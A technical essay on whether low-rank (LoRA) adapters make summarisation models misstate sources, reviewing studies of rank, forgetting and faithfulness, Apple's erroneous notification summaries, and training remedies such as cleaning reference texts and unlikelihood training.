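The order of the two versions also had a large effect on the grades. For long lists of key points, the adapter led by about 10 percentage points when its version came first and by about 28 when it came second. Google averaged the two orders, which is good practice, but a judge this sensitive to order may not be reliable enough to detect small changes in wording, such as a missing "may".

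One of Google's examples illustrates the risk. The prompt asked for a one-sentence teaser about ratatouille. The unadapted model wrote four sentences, the last about the 2007 film of that name. The adapted model wrote one sentence, which called the stew "a modern culinary masterpiece that has captivated audiences worldwide". The word "audiences" fits a film better than a dish, so the model may have applied praise for the film to the stew. The sentence is an excellent teaser by most of the criteria the judge was given, but its accuracy as a summary is doubtful.

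### Apple's false news notifications

The best-known errors by a system of this kind came from Apple's iPhone software, which condensed news alerts into false statements in late 2024 and early 2025. According to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion*, these included claims that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Another was that Luke Littler had won a darts championship that was still undecided. After the BBC complained, Apple promised an update to make clearer which notifications were summaries, but it gave no technical cause for the errors in its statement.

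Unless Apple changed the design before release, the system that produced the false notifications used an adapter. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, the company's technical report of July 2024, describes a model with about 3 billion weights that runs on the phone. Apple found the model good at summarising in general but had trouble making it follow the company's specifications for summaries of emails, messages and notifications, so it trained a LoRA adapter for them. A larger Apple model wrote the training summaries, and filters removed those that broke the rules or failed checks such as entailment.

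The adapter may not have been at fault. The original model might have made the same mistakes, and so might the larger model that wrote the training summaries, if the filters missed some of them. Apple had also compressed the phone's model to an average of 3.7 bits per weight, which might have introduced errors. The feature itself combines several notifications from one app into a single sentence. News alerts are already very short summaries of articles, and when several about different people arrive together, a fact about one person can easily end up attached to another.

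Apple's published tests can't separate these causes because its graders didn't grade Apple's own model without the summarising adapter. They rated 74.9% of the adapted model's notification summaries good and 10.0% poor, a better result than for three competing models. A summary could also be rated poor for its style, length or incompleteness, so the 10.0% isn't a rate of false statements. In a separate overview, Apple (2024) acknowledged that its summaries "occasionally remove important nuance", but didn't link this to the adapter.

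Compression had slightly damaged Apple's model, so Apple first trained a general adapter to repair it, then used that adapter's weights as the starting point for the summarising adapter. Removing every adapter would therefore leave a model in worse condition than Apple ever intended to use. The right comparison is between the summarising adapter and the repair adapter, on the same groups of notifications. A third run with the uncompressed model would show how much compression contributed to the errors. Apple could have done all this internally, but outsiders have neither the original inputs nor the outputs of the other versions.

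Apple later changed the design of the summaries and switched them off for news, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence summaries are imperfect*. The news summaries returned with warnings in test versions of iOS 26, according to Gadget Hacks. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* reports that in June 2026 Apple announced a third generation of its models, built with Google. Testing a current iPhone would therefore show little about what went wrong in 2024.

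## Does the low-rank update itself shift meaning?

Comparing a model with and without its adapter can show that training added errors, but not why. Liao and colleagues suspect that the low rank itself shifts meaning by forcing text through the small matrix A, and they designed Magical to prevent this. If they are right, a developer could remove errors by redesigning the adapter, without changing the training texts. The evidence so far is weak. No published study seems to have counted reversals or misattributions at several ranks, and in the closest test, on news summaries, lower-rank adapters produced more faithful summaries.

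### Two clouds of points

At rank 8, LoRA's matrix A reduces a layer's input from thousands of numbers to eight, and every change LoRA makes to the layer's output is computed from those eight. Liao and colleagues doubt that such a restricted update can condense a text and change its style while keeping its meaning.

Their main evidence is a density plot. They recorded the activations of one randomly chosen block of the model for the original expert texts and for the lay texts that the LoRA model generated. They then reduced each text to two numbers, its positions along the two leading directions of what they call a semantic subspace. The expert and lay texts form clearly different clouds. The paper calls this a semantic shift and concludes that LoRA has no mechanism for preserving meaning.

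The LoRA formula gives some reason to doubt that the low-rank update itself shifts meaning, because the update is added to the layer's original output W₀x, which stays the same. If the input x has 4,096 numbers and the rank is 8, the adapter's matrix A maps at least 4,088 independent directions to zero, so the part of x along those directions doesn't affect the adapter's output. A low rank therefore limits how many features of a text can trigger a change. The update could still cause errors if training made its effect along the few remaining directions strong enough to disturb other things the model does.

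### How Magical works

Magical, which Liao and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, learns from three datasets at once: Cochrane, eLife and PLOS Genetics, with about 4,000 to 4,600 training pairs each. All three share one matrix A, but each has its own B:

y = W₀x + Σ αᵢBᵢAx

Here αᵢ is 1 for one dataset and 0 for the others. The shared A is meant to pick out the content, and each Bᵢ to express it in the style of its dataset. On the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, this method trains 42 million weights, compared with 62 million for three separate adapters.

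Magical gives A extra training in only some layers. To choose them, Liao and colleagues pair expert texts with lay texts, some from the same document and some from different ones. For each layer, they train a linear classifier on the model's activations to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, using four fifths of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. The K layers with the highest accuracy count as semantically relevant. For Llama 3.1, K is 16 out of 32.

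In those layers, a contrastive loss pulls each expert text towards its own lay version and away from the lay versions of other documents:

L = −log [ Σ exp(sim(x, x′)/τ) over x′ in P ÷ Σ exp(sim(x, x′)/τ) over x′ in P and N ]

In this formula, x is the expert text's representation after A, P contains that text's own lay version, N contains the other lay versions, and sim is cosine similarity. The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. (The printed formula has τ inside the similarity in the numerator, presumably a misprint, since it would have no effect there.) The model's input is only the expert text, so the program encodes the lay texts with the A from the previous training step and stores the results. The contrastive loss is added to the ordinary training loss with a weight of 0.3 for Llama 3.1.

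The method still needs a way to choose which B to use. Liao and colleagues tried a router, a small learned component that chooses based on the text, but its choices were almost random. They therefore chose B by hand, according to the dataset each text came from. They suggest that a recommendation program could pick a style to suit the reader, but they haven't built one.

### The scores

Across three models and three datasets, Magical scored on average 4.8% higher than the next best method on ROUGE-1 and 16% higher on BLEU.

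| Method | Cochrane | eLife | PLOS Genetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 41.67 | 35.82 | 39.13 |
| One LoRA adapter for all three datasets | 41.32 | 48.25 | 41.98 |
| A separate LoRA adapter for each | 40.19 | 49.40 | 47.55 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.20 | 48.76 | 44.81 |
| Magical without the contrastive loss | 45.09 | 49.67 | 48.35 |
| Magical | 45.71 | 50.44 | 48.77 |

Two language models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also graded all the outputs from 1 to 10. Two experts in medical data analysis graded outputs for 60 sources, 20 from each dataset. They saw each source with both lay versions but did not know which system had written which. These are the averages over the three datasets:

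| Judge | LoRA | Magical |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6.95 | 7.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.96 | 7.86 |
| Expert 1 | 6.97 | 8.33 |
| Expert 2 | 7.02 | 8.08 |

Magical won with every judge on every dataset, which is good evidence that people would prefer its texts but weaker evidence that the texts are faithful to the source. The experts could have noticed a reversed finding, but they gave each text one overall grade, which the paper describes as a measure of clarity and quality. Magical tends to explain medical terms, as in the newborn example, and that alone could have raised its grade.

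Liao and colleagues didn't run any checker that compares claims with the source. The newborn and temple examples are the paper's only direct evidence on whether Magical reverses fewer findings than plain LoRA. The three test sets contain only 1,021 sources, so an entailment model could check all the outputs with little compute.

The paper offers BERTScore as its numerical test of whether meaning survives.

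| Method | Cochrane | eLife | PLOS Genetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 85.81 | 85.25 | 86.73 |
| LoRA | 88.22 | 84.50 | 89.61 |
| Magical | 90.79 | 86.80 | 91.94 |

Magical again has the highest BERTScores, but plain LoRA beats prompting on two of the three datasets. These scores give no support to the paper's hypothesis that an ordinary adapter reduces fidelity. If BERTScore measured fidelity, they would mean that the adapter usually improves it. But BERTScore responds so little to reversals of meaning that the scores don't show that LoRA preserves meaning either.

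### What the clouds could mean

Expert and lay texts differ in vocabulary and sentence length, so a model's activations would differ between them even if every lay text were faithful. If changing the style added the same vector s to the representation of every text, the lay representations would be shifted from the expert ones by s, but the differences between documents would not change.

A density plot also doesn't show which lay text belongs to which source. Pairing every summary with the wrong study would leave the plot unchanged.

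The choice of layer matters too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Semantic Abstraction in Biomedical Texts*, Gourisetty, Mohanty and colleagues compared how four biomedical language models represent technical and plain sentences with the same meaning. The representations converged in the middle to late layers. If Llama behaves similarly, even perfect paraphrases would form separate clusters in an early layer, and a randomly chosen block could easily be an early one.

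Liao and colleagues do not plot the human-written lay texts for the same sources or the outputs of full fine-tuning as controls. If the human-written lay texts lie as far from the expert texts as LoRA's outputs do, the plot is measuring style. Plotting the outputs of full fine-tuning would show whether the distance is related to rank.

They do show that the clouds overlap much more with Magical's constraint on A. This confirms that the contrastive loss works as intended, since it trains A to give expert and lay texts similar representations. But the loss compares each source with lay texts about other studies. A summary of the newborn trials that reversed the finding would resemble its source far more than a summary about yeast genes would. A can therefore achieve a low loss by encoding the topic without encoding whether the treatment worked.

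The difference in activations is probably real, at least in the plotted block. We don't yet know whether it corresponds to any change in the summaries' claims.

### Where the gain comes from

The contrastive loss is the part of Magical meant to protect meaning. Removing it lowers ROUGE-1 by only 0.6 points on average, and Magical keeps about three quarters of its lead over separate LoRA adapters. Most of that lead is therefore not evidence for the theory about meaning. The loss could still have a larger effect on reversals of meaning, which ROUGE barely detects.

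Even the 0.6 points may be noise. The paper reports two tests on Llama 3.1 that apply the contrastive loss to every layer, one by removing the layer selection and the other by setting K to 32. They should give about the same result, but their ROUGE-1 scores on Cochrane are 41.41 and 44.02. This unexplained gap of 2.6 points is about four times the effect of removing the loss on that dataset. The paper gives no error bars.

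The gap also weakens the claim that applying the constraint to all layers is harmful. The paper lists K = 32 for the smaller Llama 3.2, but that model has only 28 layers, so the constraint must have covered all of them. Magical had its largest ROUGE-1 lead, 11% on Cochrane, with this model.

Sharing one B among the datasets lowers scores much more, by 4.5 points on average. This supports the paper's other argument, that datasets with conflicting styles interfere with each other in a single adapter. But the evidence seems to contain a copying error. In the comparison of one adapter with three separate ones, the single adapter's twelve scores are identical for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, another company's model. The same twelve scores appear for Magical with a single B on Llama 3.1, so the Qwen row is probably the copy.

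The comparison on Qwen is therefore unusable. Separate adapters did better on all three datasets with Llama 3.2 and on two with Llama 3.1, so the argument about style still holds. The repeated scores also suggest that the "single B" version was an ordinary LoRA adapter without the contrastive loss. In that case, about 3.9 of the 4.5 points come from the separate B matrices and the rest from the loss.

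Setting the switch by hand gave Magical an unfair advantage over the single adapter, which wasn't given the target style, but not over the separate adapters, since someone has to pick the right one of those too. Liao and colleagues report that Magical still beat plain LoRA when only 60% of the choices were right. A publisher with one house style wouldn't need to choose between styles, but it would also have less use for several B matrices.

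In another test, they froze the A trained on the three datasets and trained only a new B on EASI, a fourth collection of simplified medical texts. ROUGE-1 was 53.82, compared with 51.74 for a new LoRA adapter with both A and B trained on EASI. This suggests that A learned something reusable. A comparison with a frozen random A would have been useful, because training only B with a random A might do nearly as well.

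### New directions in the weights

Research on how training changes weight matrices gives a more precise account of how a low-rank update might do damage. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part maps one input direction to one output direction, and its singular value measures how strongly it does so.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these directions before and after training. They call a direction y of the trained matrix an intruder dimension if

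max over i of cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the directions of the original matrix and ε is a threshold. The original directions can span the whole space and y can still resemble none of them. If y is an equal mixture of 4,096 original directions, for example, its cosine with each is only 1/64.

LoRA models had many intruders among the ten strongest directions of each matrix, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. Intruders appeared in Llama 2 models at ranks up to at least 256, but a version trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none. Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether intruders cause forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. In a rank-256 model trained on mathematics, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This lowered accuracy on the task by 0.1% and forgetting by 33.3%. Weakening original directions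 of similar strength made forgetting worse.

The intruder dimensions were therefore stronger than the task required. The same could be true of a summariser. A developer could test this without further training by weakening the summariser's intruder dimensions and counting reversals of meaning before and after. I don't know of anyone who has tried this.

Rank is only one influence on whether intruders appear. *The Intruder Threshold* derives a critical strength for each layer:

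s* = θ / (γσ₁)

Here θ depends only on the original matrix, σ₁ is the largest singular value of BA, and γ is α/r. When s* is below 1, the theory predicts an intruder at the strength actually used. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one on 82% of layers.

For Mistral-7B, raising the rank from 8 to 256 increased the share of matrices with intruders from 49% to 91%. Halving the learning rate at rank 256 cut that share to 27%, a larger change than the 32-fold increase in rank had caused. Halving the rate also reduced the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 4.71 to 1.12 on Wikipedia articles, without lowering the model's score on mathematics problems.

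Whether intruders appear also depends on the base model. With the same training recipe at rank 256, they appeared in 91% of Mistral's matrices and in none of those in OLMo 2, a model of about the same size. Anyone claiming that low rank shifts meaning in general would have to explain this difference.

### Rank and forgetting

Studies of forgetting disagree about how much rank matters. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on programming and mathematics at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. After four rounds of training, the models solved 36% of problems on a programming test at rank 16 and 42% at rank 64. The best result at rank 256 was 50%, the same as for full fine-tuning. Models trained at higher ranks generally forgot more. On three tests of common sense and school science,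 the average score after training on programming was 0.509 for rank 64 and 0.414 for full fine-tuning.

By this account, a low rank protects the model. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both do the task equally well, but that it forgets more at high learning rates. When they fixed the constant α at 8, models of every rank had intruder dimensions and forgot much more than models with α = 2r. Changing the rank without changing α also changes γ, the factor that multiplies the update.

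*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics or medicine and then tested them on instruction following, general knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the drop in average score on these tests, in percentage points. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) is an alternative to LoRA that multiplies the original matrix by a rotation.

| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, medicine | Llama, mathematics | Llama, medicine |
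|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 17.2 | 21.2 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.8 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 25.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 22.3 |
| OFT, block size 32 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 27.0 |

No column shows a steady rise or fall with rank. LoRA forgot slightly less than full fine-tuning in three columns and more in the fourth, while OFT did best in all four. Huang and colleagues say OFT did best because it preserves the structure of the original weights.

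In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) object that PEFT-Arena used one learning rate for all methods and trained each configuration once. They chose a learning rate for each method on separate data, trained each configuration with three random seeds, and measured forgetting by the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. With this setup, LoRA caused the least forgetting in four of six tests on mathematics and in both tests on programming. Training Llama on programming raised the loss by 0.011 with LoRA, 0.025 with OFT and 0.043 with PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the strongest directions of the original matrix.

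Li and colleagues have the better controls, so I trust their ranking of LoRA and OFT more. The two studies also measure different things, and a model can get worse at following instructions while still predicting Wikipedia text well. Both tested Qwen and Llama, so the choice of model family can't easily explain the disagreement. They agree that models trained with PiSSA tend to forget a great deal.

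Such careful controls are rare. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduced fine-tuning methods. Only nine clearly trained both the new method and its main rival more than once and reported how much the results varied. Only seven clearly used separate validation data to choose among at least three learning rates for each method. Magical's comparison with LoRA has the same weakness, since the paper lists Magical's learning rates but reports no search for LoRA's.

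In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues report the opposite, that rank dominates forgetting. They trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen model on medical exam questions and tested it on 57 school and university subjects. They also report that the pattern of forgetting changes when r/d reaches about 1. If r is the rank and d is the width of the model's vectors, as is usual, an adapter at that threshold isn't low-rank, and every ordinary adapter falls far below it.

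The same paper also shows that the training data strongly affects forgetting, regardless of rank. Mixing 100 general examples into the training reduced forgetting from 0.352 to 0.142, and using 100 "endogenous" examples, apparently written by the model itself, reduced it to 0.070.

### Why forgetting isn't infidelity

None of these studies checked whether an output agrees with a source. A model that has forgotten facts could even summarise more faithfully, because it has less outside knowledge to add.

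Losing other abilities could make summaries less accurate. One of the three tests that Biderman and colleagues used, WinoGrande, measures how well a model works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. A summariser that got worse at this would be more likely to attribute a lawyer's argument to the court. We can't tell how large this risk is from the published averages, because they combine WinoGrande with two tests that are less relevant to summarising.

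PEFT-Arena does contain a better tool for testing the idea behind Magical. Huang and colleagues ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same texts, centred both sets of activations, and computed

d = min ‖X₁R − X₀‖ / ‖X₀‖

where X₀ and X₁ are the activations of the original and the tuned model and R is the rotation that best aligns them. A large d means that training has changed how the texts relate to one another. Across 20 trained models and eight places in the network, d had a correlation of 0.71 with forgetting.

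Both models read the same text, so differences in style between texts can't affect the result, unlike in the density plots. Running this comparison on expert texts, with both plain LoRA and Magical, would show whether the constraint on A keeps the tuned model closer to the original model, but not whether the summaries are correct.

### Rank and faithfulness in summaries

*Low-Rank Adaptation for Multilingual Summarization* (2023) comes closest to testing how rank affects faithfulness to the source. It compares LoRA at several ranks with full fine-tuning, including on XLSum, a collection of news articles in many languages. On XLSum, LoRA at rank 4 scored 2.08 ROUGE-L points below full fine-tuning. But LoRA's summaries were more faithful, and the lower ranks scored better on an entailment model and on SEAHORSE, a set of measures trained on human ratings.

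The result goes against the idea that squeezing text through a narrow A distorts its meaning, since the lowest ranks should then have done worst. But there are other possible explanations. The rank-4 summaries were about 6% shorter than those from full fine-tuning, so they had slightly less room for errors. The references may also contain unsupported claims, and a model that imitates the references less closely would repeat fewer of those claims. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) cites a theoretical result consistent with this, that a low rank makes an adapter more robust to noise by limiting how much it can memorise.

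The only results for legal text are ROUGE scores. *Low-Resource Court Judgment Summarization for Common Law Systems* (2024) tested QLoRA adapters on court judgments at ranks 8, 16 and 32.

| Model | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 47.91 | 40.35 | 42.04 |
| LLaMA-13B | 48.09 | 48.54 | 46.86 |
| Vicuna-7B | 47.62 | 48.26 | 46.22 |
| Vicuna-13B | 50.66 | 49.66 | 50.44 |

These ROUGE-1 scores show no benefit from a higher rank. LLaMA-7B's score fell by more than seven points, but no other model had a similar drop, so this looks more like one bad training run than an effect of rank.

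### An experiment that would isolate rank

To find out whether low rank causes errors, researchers would have to change the rank and hold everything else constant. They should use a single dataset with one style and have people confirm that every reference follows from its source, since faulty references could cause the same errors at any rank. They would fine-tune the same base model on this dataset at, say, ranks 1, 8, 64 and 512, and also with full fine-tuning. Each version needs its own tuned learning rate and at least five random seeds.

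It is hard to separate the effect of an update's rank from the effect of its strength. Suppose an update has r nonzero singular values, all equal to σ. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is σ√r. A rank-4 update is therefore four times as strong in each direction as a rank-64 update of the same overall size. If the two are equally strong in each direction, the rank-64 update is four times as large overall. No single comparison can match both, so researchers need one comparison at equal overall size and another at equal strength per direction. They can rescale a finished adapter without further training by changing the scaling factor α.

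Two updates of the same size can do very different amounts of damage, depending on which layers they change. *The Intruder Threshold* reports a test on Mistral in which equal amounts of update were injected into two groups of layers. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when the update went into layers where the theory predicted intruders, but only to 39 when it went into the others.

The researchers could also run a test that needs no retraining. They would take the update from full fine-tuning, keep only its r strongest directions, and scale the result back up to the original size. If reversals became more common as r fell, low rank would be a likely cause. They would also have to check that the model still summarises competently, because cutting directions may remove some of what it learned.

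A comparison of ranks should count faulty claims and list reversals and misattributions separately. Reviewers shouldn't know the rank, and the results should include errors per claim as well as per summary, since summary length may change with rank. If two ranks had error rates of 7.6% and 5.4%, and reviewers' verdicts differed between the ranks on 5% of documents, a paired test would need about 850 documents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

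If errors fell as the rank rose, in both the equal-size and the equal-strength comparisons, Liao and colleagues would be right that low rank is a problem. If errors followed the strength of the update at every rank, developers should look at the learning rate and α instead. If all the trained versions, including the fully fine-tuned one, made more errors than the unadapted model, and by the same amount, the training texts would probably be the cause.

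Researchers could test Magical's remedy on the same models by training them at each rank with and without the contrastive loss and comparing the number of reversals. If the loss prevented reversals at rank 8 but made no difference at rank 512, that would be strong evidence that the narrow channel through A causes the reversals.

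## Changing the training texts and settings to reduce errors

Nobody knows yet whether low rank causes reversals, so a developer who finds too many errors has little reason to start by redesigning the adapter. Correcting the references is better supported by evidence, and trying other settings takes little more than computing time and some reading. It makes sense to try a new training objective last because it takes more work. Few studies of these remedies counted reversals or misattributions separately, so a remedy may lower the total but leave the most dangerous errors in place.

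### Auditing the references

A well-written reference text can be a bad training target if it contains information that isn't in the source. When eLife's lay summaries add background, or doctors' discharge instructions include facts missing from the hospital notes, a model trained on them learns to add similar details, which it has to invent for a new document.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested the effect of removing unsupported details from training texts. They took 100 sets of discharge instructions written by doctors at a Boston hospital, with the doctors' account of each patient's stay as the source. Two senior medical students found 286 errors in the instructions, of which 15 were contradictions and the rest were unsupported details. Hegselmann and colleagues deleted or replaced the marked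 passages, then trained one LoRA adapter for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on the original texts and another on the cleaned ones. The students marked the errors in both adapters' instructions for 20 new patients, without knowing which adapter had produced each set.

| | Original references | Cleaned references |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per summary | 2.60 | 1.55 |
| Missing key facts per summary | 3.77 | 3.73 |
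| Unexplained medical jargon per summary | 1.05 | 1.68 |
| Average length in words | 98 | 96 |
| Contradictions in all 20 summaries | 3 | 4 |

Cleaning the references removed about 40% of the errors, and the summaries stayed just as complete. Unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7. Contradictions, which include reversals, did not become less common, but the counts are too small to show a change reliably. Misattributions were not counted as a separate category.

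One error that disappeared concerned an invented patient with pneumonia and heart failure. The adapter trained on the original texts generated an instruction to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 milligrams twice a day, which the source did not support. The other adapter generated an instruction to keep taking the same medicines as before. Both outputs wrongly included advice to continue antibiotics at home.

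The test included only 20 patients. Treating the two sets of summaries as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of about −0.4 to 2.5 errors per summary. Both sets cover the same patients, so a paired analysis might narrow that range, but each adapter was trained only once. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. Seethakantha and colleagues' discharge study offers indirect support, because the errors that appeared after training on uncorrected instructions were mostly unsupported additions.

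GPT-4 with a plain prompt and no examples made 0.45 errors per summary in the same test, fewer than either adapter. A developer who can use a stronger model should therefore try that before cleaning the training texts.

Each student spent 36 hours marking the 100 original texts, including six hours settling disagreements, and the rewriting took more time. GPT-4 couldn't replace the students, because it found only about 21% of the passages they had marked, and only 20% of its own flags matched theirs. Today's models should do much better, but a developer should check one against a few dozen hand-marked references before using it to edit thousands.

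Word-overlap scores can't show whether the cleaning has worked, because imitating the faults raises them. An older model, fully fine-tuned on 80,140 uncorrected references, had the best ROUGE scores in the study. The students gave a version of that model trained on 20,942 uncorrected references a median grade of 3 out of 5 for consistency with the source, compared with 4 for a Llama adapter trained on references that the team had cleaned and edited for style.

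Deletion isn't the only repair. If the missing fact is in another document, such as the patient's medication list, the developer can add that document to the model's input and keep the reference as it is. Another option is to leave the text alone and exclude the unsupported tokens from the loss:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ

where mₜ is 0 for an unsupported token and 1 for any other. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, describe earlier research that did this, and a related method that needs no labels because it gives less weight to all tokens with a high loss. That shortcut carries a risk. A model inclined to reverse a finding also has a high loss on "not", 2.30 in the mortality example, so the rule could weaken the very correction it needs.

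Hegselmann and colleagues removed additions but didn't restore conditions that the doctors had dropped. An audit should do both, and for judgments it should also check that each sentence is attributed to the right speaker. If a random sample suggests that 2% of references turn "may reduce" into "reduces", a training set of 5,000 pairs contains about 100 examples that train the model to overstate.

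### Training that weakens the use of the source

Fine-tuning can teach a model to rely less on its source even when the reference answers contain no errors. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion weights on general collections of instructions and answers. At intervals, they tested the models on passages that contradict well-known facts, such as a text in which Lyon is the capital of France. For Llama 2, the share of answers that followed passages about invented world events rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training, then gradually fell. In many cases, the peak came well before the model had seen all the training data once. Scores on standard tests, including one of reading comprehension, kept rising long afterwards.

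Fine-tuning can first increase and then reduce a model's use of the supplied text, because the training set mixes two kinds of examples. Some require the text, such as ranking a team's players from a table of scores. Others can be answered from the model's memory, such as naming the country Lionel Messi plays for. At first the loss is highest on examples that require the text, so they dominate the updates and the model learns to use it. As that loss falls, the other examples come to dominate, and the model can improve on them by relying on its memory. Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer model. They also fine-tuned a real model after removing the quarter of examples whose answers it could best predict without the text, and its use of the text then barely declined.

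The paper's main text doesn't specify whether the models had adapters, so the effect remains unproven for LoRA. The paper is also about answering questions, not summarising. But summaries of familiar subjects contain many words that a model could predict without the source, so the same effect could occur there. It would probably cause errors about surprising findings, which unadapted models already misreport when the findings conflict with what the models treat as true.

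A developer can look for weak training examples by computing the loss on each reference twice, with the source and without it.

| Content of the reference | Loss without the source | Loss with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model already knows | Low | Low |
| New facts that the source supports | High | Low |
| Facts that the source doesn't support | High | High |

The most useful references are those whose loss is much lower when the model is given the source. Goyal and colleagues' filter uses only the loss without the source, so it would keep unsupported references. Comparing the two losses is a rough test, because unusual wording also raises both, and it works better for choosing which references to read than for discarding them automatically.

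Developers can also add altered pairs to the training set, in which the source and the reference both say something that the model doesn't expect. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses this approach for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Goyal and colleagues found that adding altered examples equal to 10% of the training set helped with biographies containing swapped names, which resembled the added examples, but not with altered versions of famous sayings. Accuracy on the reading test fell from 76% to 62%. A developer of a summariser would probably need separate altered pairs for trial results and for judgments in which the lawyer and the court swap positions, and would have to check that summaries of ordinary documents didn't get worse.

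Goyal and colleagues also tried training only the query and key matrices, which determine where a model's attention goes. This improved the model's use of the text on one of their three tests, but could lower the standard scores. Developers can easily do the same with LoRA, since they choose which matrices get an adapter.

The prompt format also matters. Chat models use a template that marks which words come from the user. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, hid a sentence in a long text and had eight models retrieve it. Most did worse after instruction tuning, and removing the template largely reversed the decline. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 recovered 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. A developer could train one summarising adapter with the template and one without, then compare their errors.

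Mixing general examples into the training set protects a model against forgetting, but Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models rely more on a supplied text when their training examples include one. It therefore seems best to add general examples that come with a text. These examples also need filtering, because training on a large reading comprehension set weakened the use of the text until Goyal and colleagues removed the redundant questions. Wang and colleagues instead marked the examples that depended on the user's text, so that the model could learn when to use that text. The marker would add little in a training set made up only of summaries, because every example would carry it.

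### Epochs, learning rate, rank and the choice of checkpoint

The number of epochs, or passes through the training data, is the easiest setting to explore, because a developer can save the adapter at intervals and compare these checkpoints. Several findings support stopping early. Use of the text peaked early in training, extra epochs sometimes lowered Phi Silica's fidelity, and Huang and colleagues cite research in which longer training on faulty references made summaries less accurate.

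Loss on held-out references is a poor guide to when to stop, as these invented results illustrate.

| Checkpoint | Loss | ROUGE-1 | Faulty summaries in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an epoch | 1.08 | 41.0 | 9 |
| One epoch | 1.02 | 42.6 | 8 |
| Two epochs | 0.99 | 43.4 | 15 |
| Three epochs | 0.98 | 43.7 | 19 |

The developer would choose three epochs if guided by loss or ROUGE, and would more than double the errors. Checking the summaries against the sources favours stopping after half an epoch or one epoch. Those two differ by a single summary, so the developer can choose the one with the better ROUGE score.

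Choosing the best of many checkpoints makes the chosen one look better than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true error rate of 6%, or an average of 12 faulty summaries in 200. If their errors were independent, the checkpoint with the fewest would have only about seven. The developer therefore has to test the chosen checkpoint again on other documents. An entailment checker can screen the checkpoints first, so that people read summaries from only the best two or three.

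The learning rate is worth adjusting before the rank. In the Mistral experiments, halving it did more to prevent strong new directions in the weights than a large cut in rank, though nobody measured the effect on summaries. Liu and Demberg (2024) found in *RST-LoRA* that ROUGE rose with rank on long documents, with smaller gains beyond rank 8, but the lowest ranks gave the most faithful summaries in the multilingual news study. Rank 8 is a reasonable starting point.

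### Penalising the words that are wrong

Huang and colleagues trained models on mistakes as well as on the usual texts to imitate. Four models with 1 to 8 billion weights summarised news articles and chats, and GPT-4o marked the words that conflicted with the source. It found such words in 30% of the chat summaries by the best of the four, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The researchers then trained rank-128 adapters for one epoch and compared three ways of using the marks.

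Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the loss on the marked tokens, so training lowers log p, where p is the model's probability for the token. Unlikelihood training lowers −log(1 − p) instead. Both make the wrong token less likely by lowering its logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability. The size of the gradient on the logit is 1 − p for gradient ascent and p for unlikelihood training. When p is 0.9, the gradients are 0.1 and 0.9, and when p has fallen to 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.01. Unlikelihood training therefore weakens as the wrong token becomes less likely, while gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely.

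Gradient ascent helped only when the mistakes had a weight of about 1% in training, and higher weights eventually left the model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training gave steady improvements at weights of up to 70%.

The third method, task vector negation, trains one adapter on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then subtracts part of the second:

W = W₀ + (1 − ε)Δ₊ − εΔ₋

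Here Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the two adapters' updates. The developer can try different values of ε without retraining. But the unfaithful adapter has also learned how to write a summary. If both updates contain a shared part c, the result contains (1 − 2ε)c, which is zero at ε = 0.5. That may be why large values of ε made most of the models worse.

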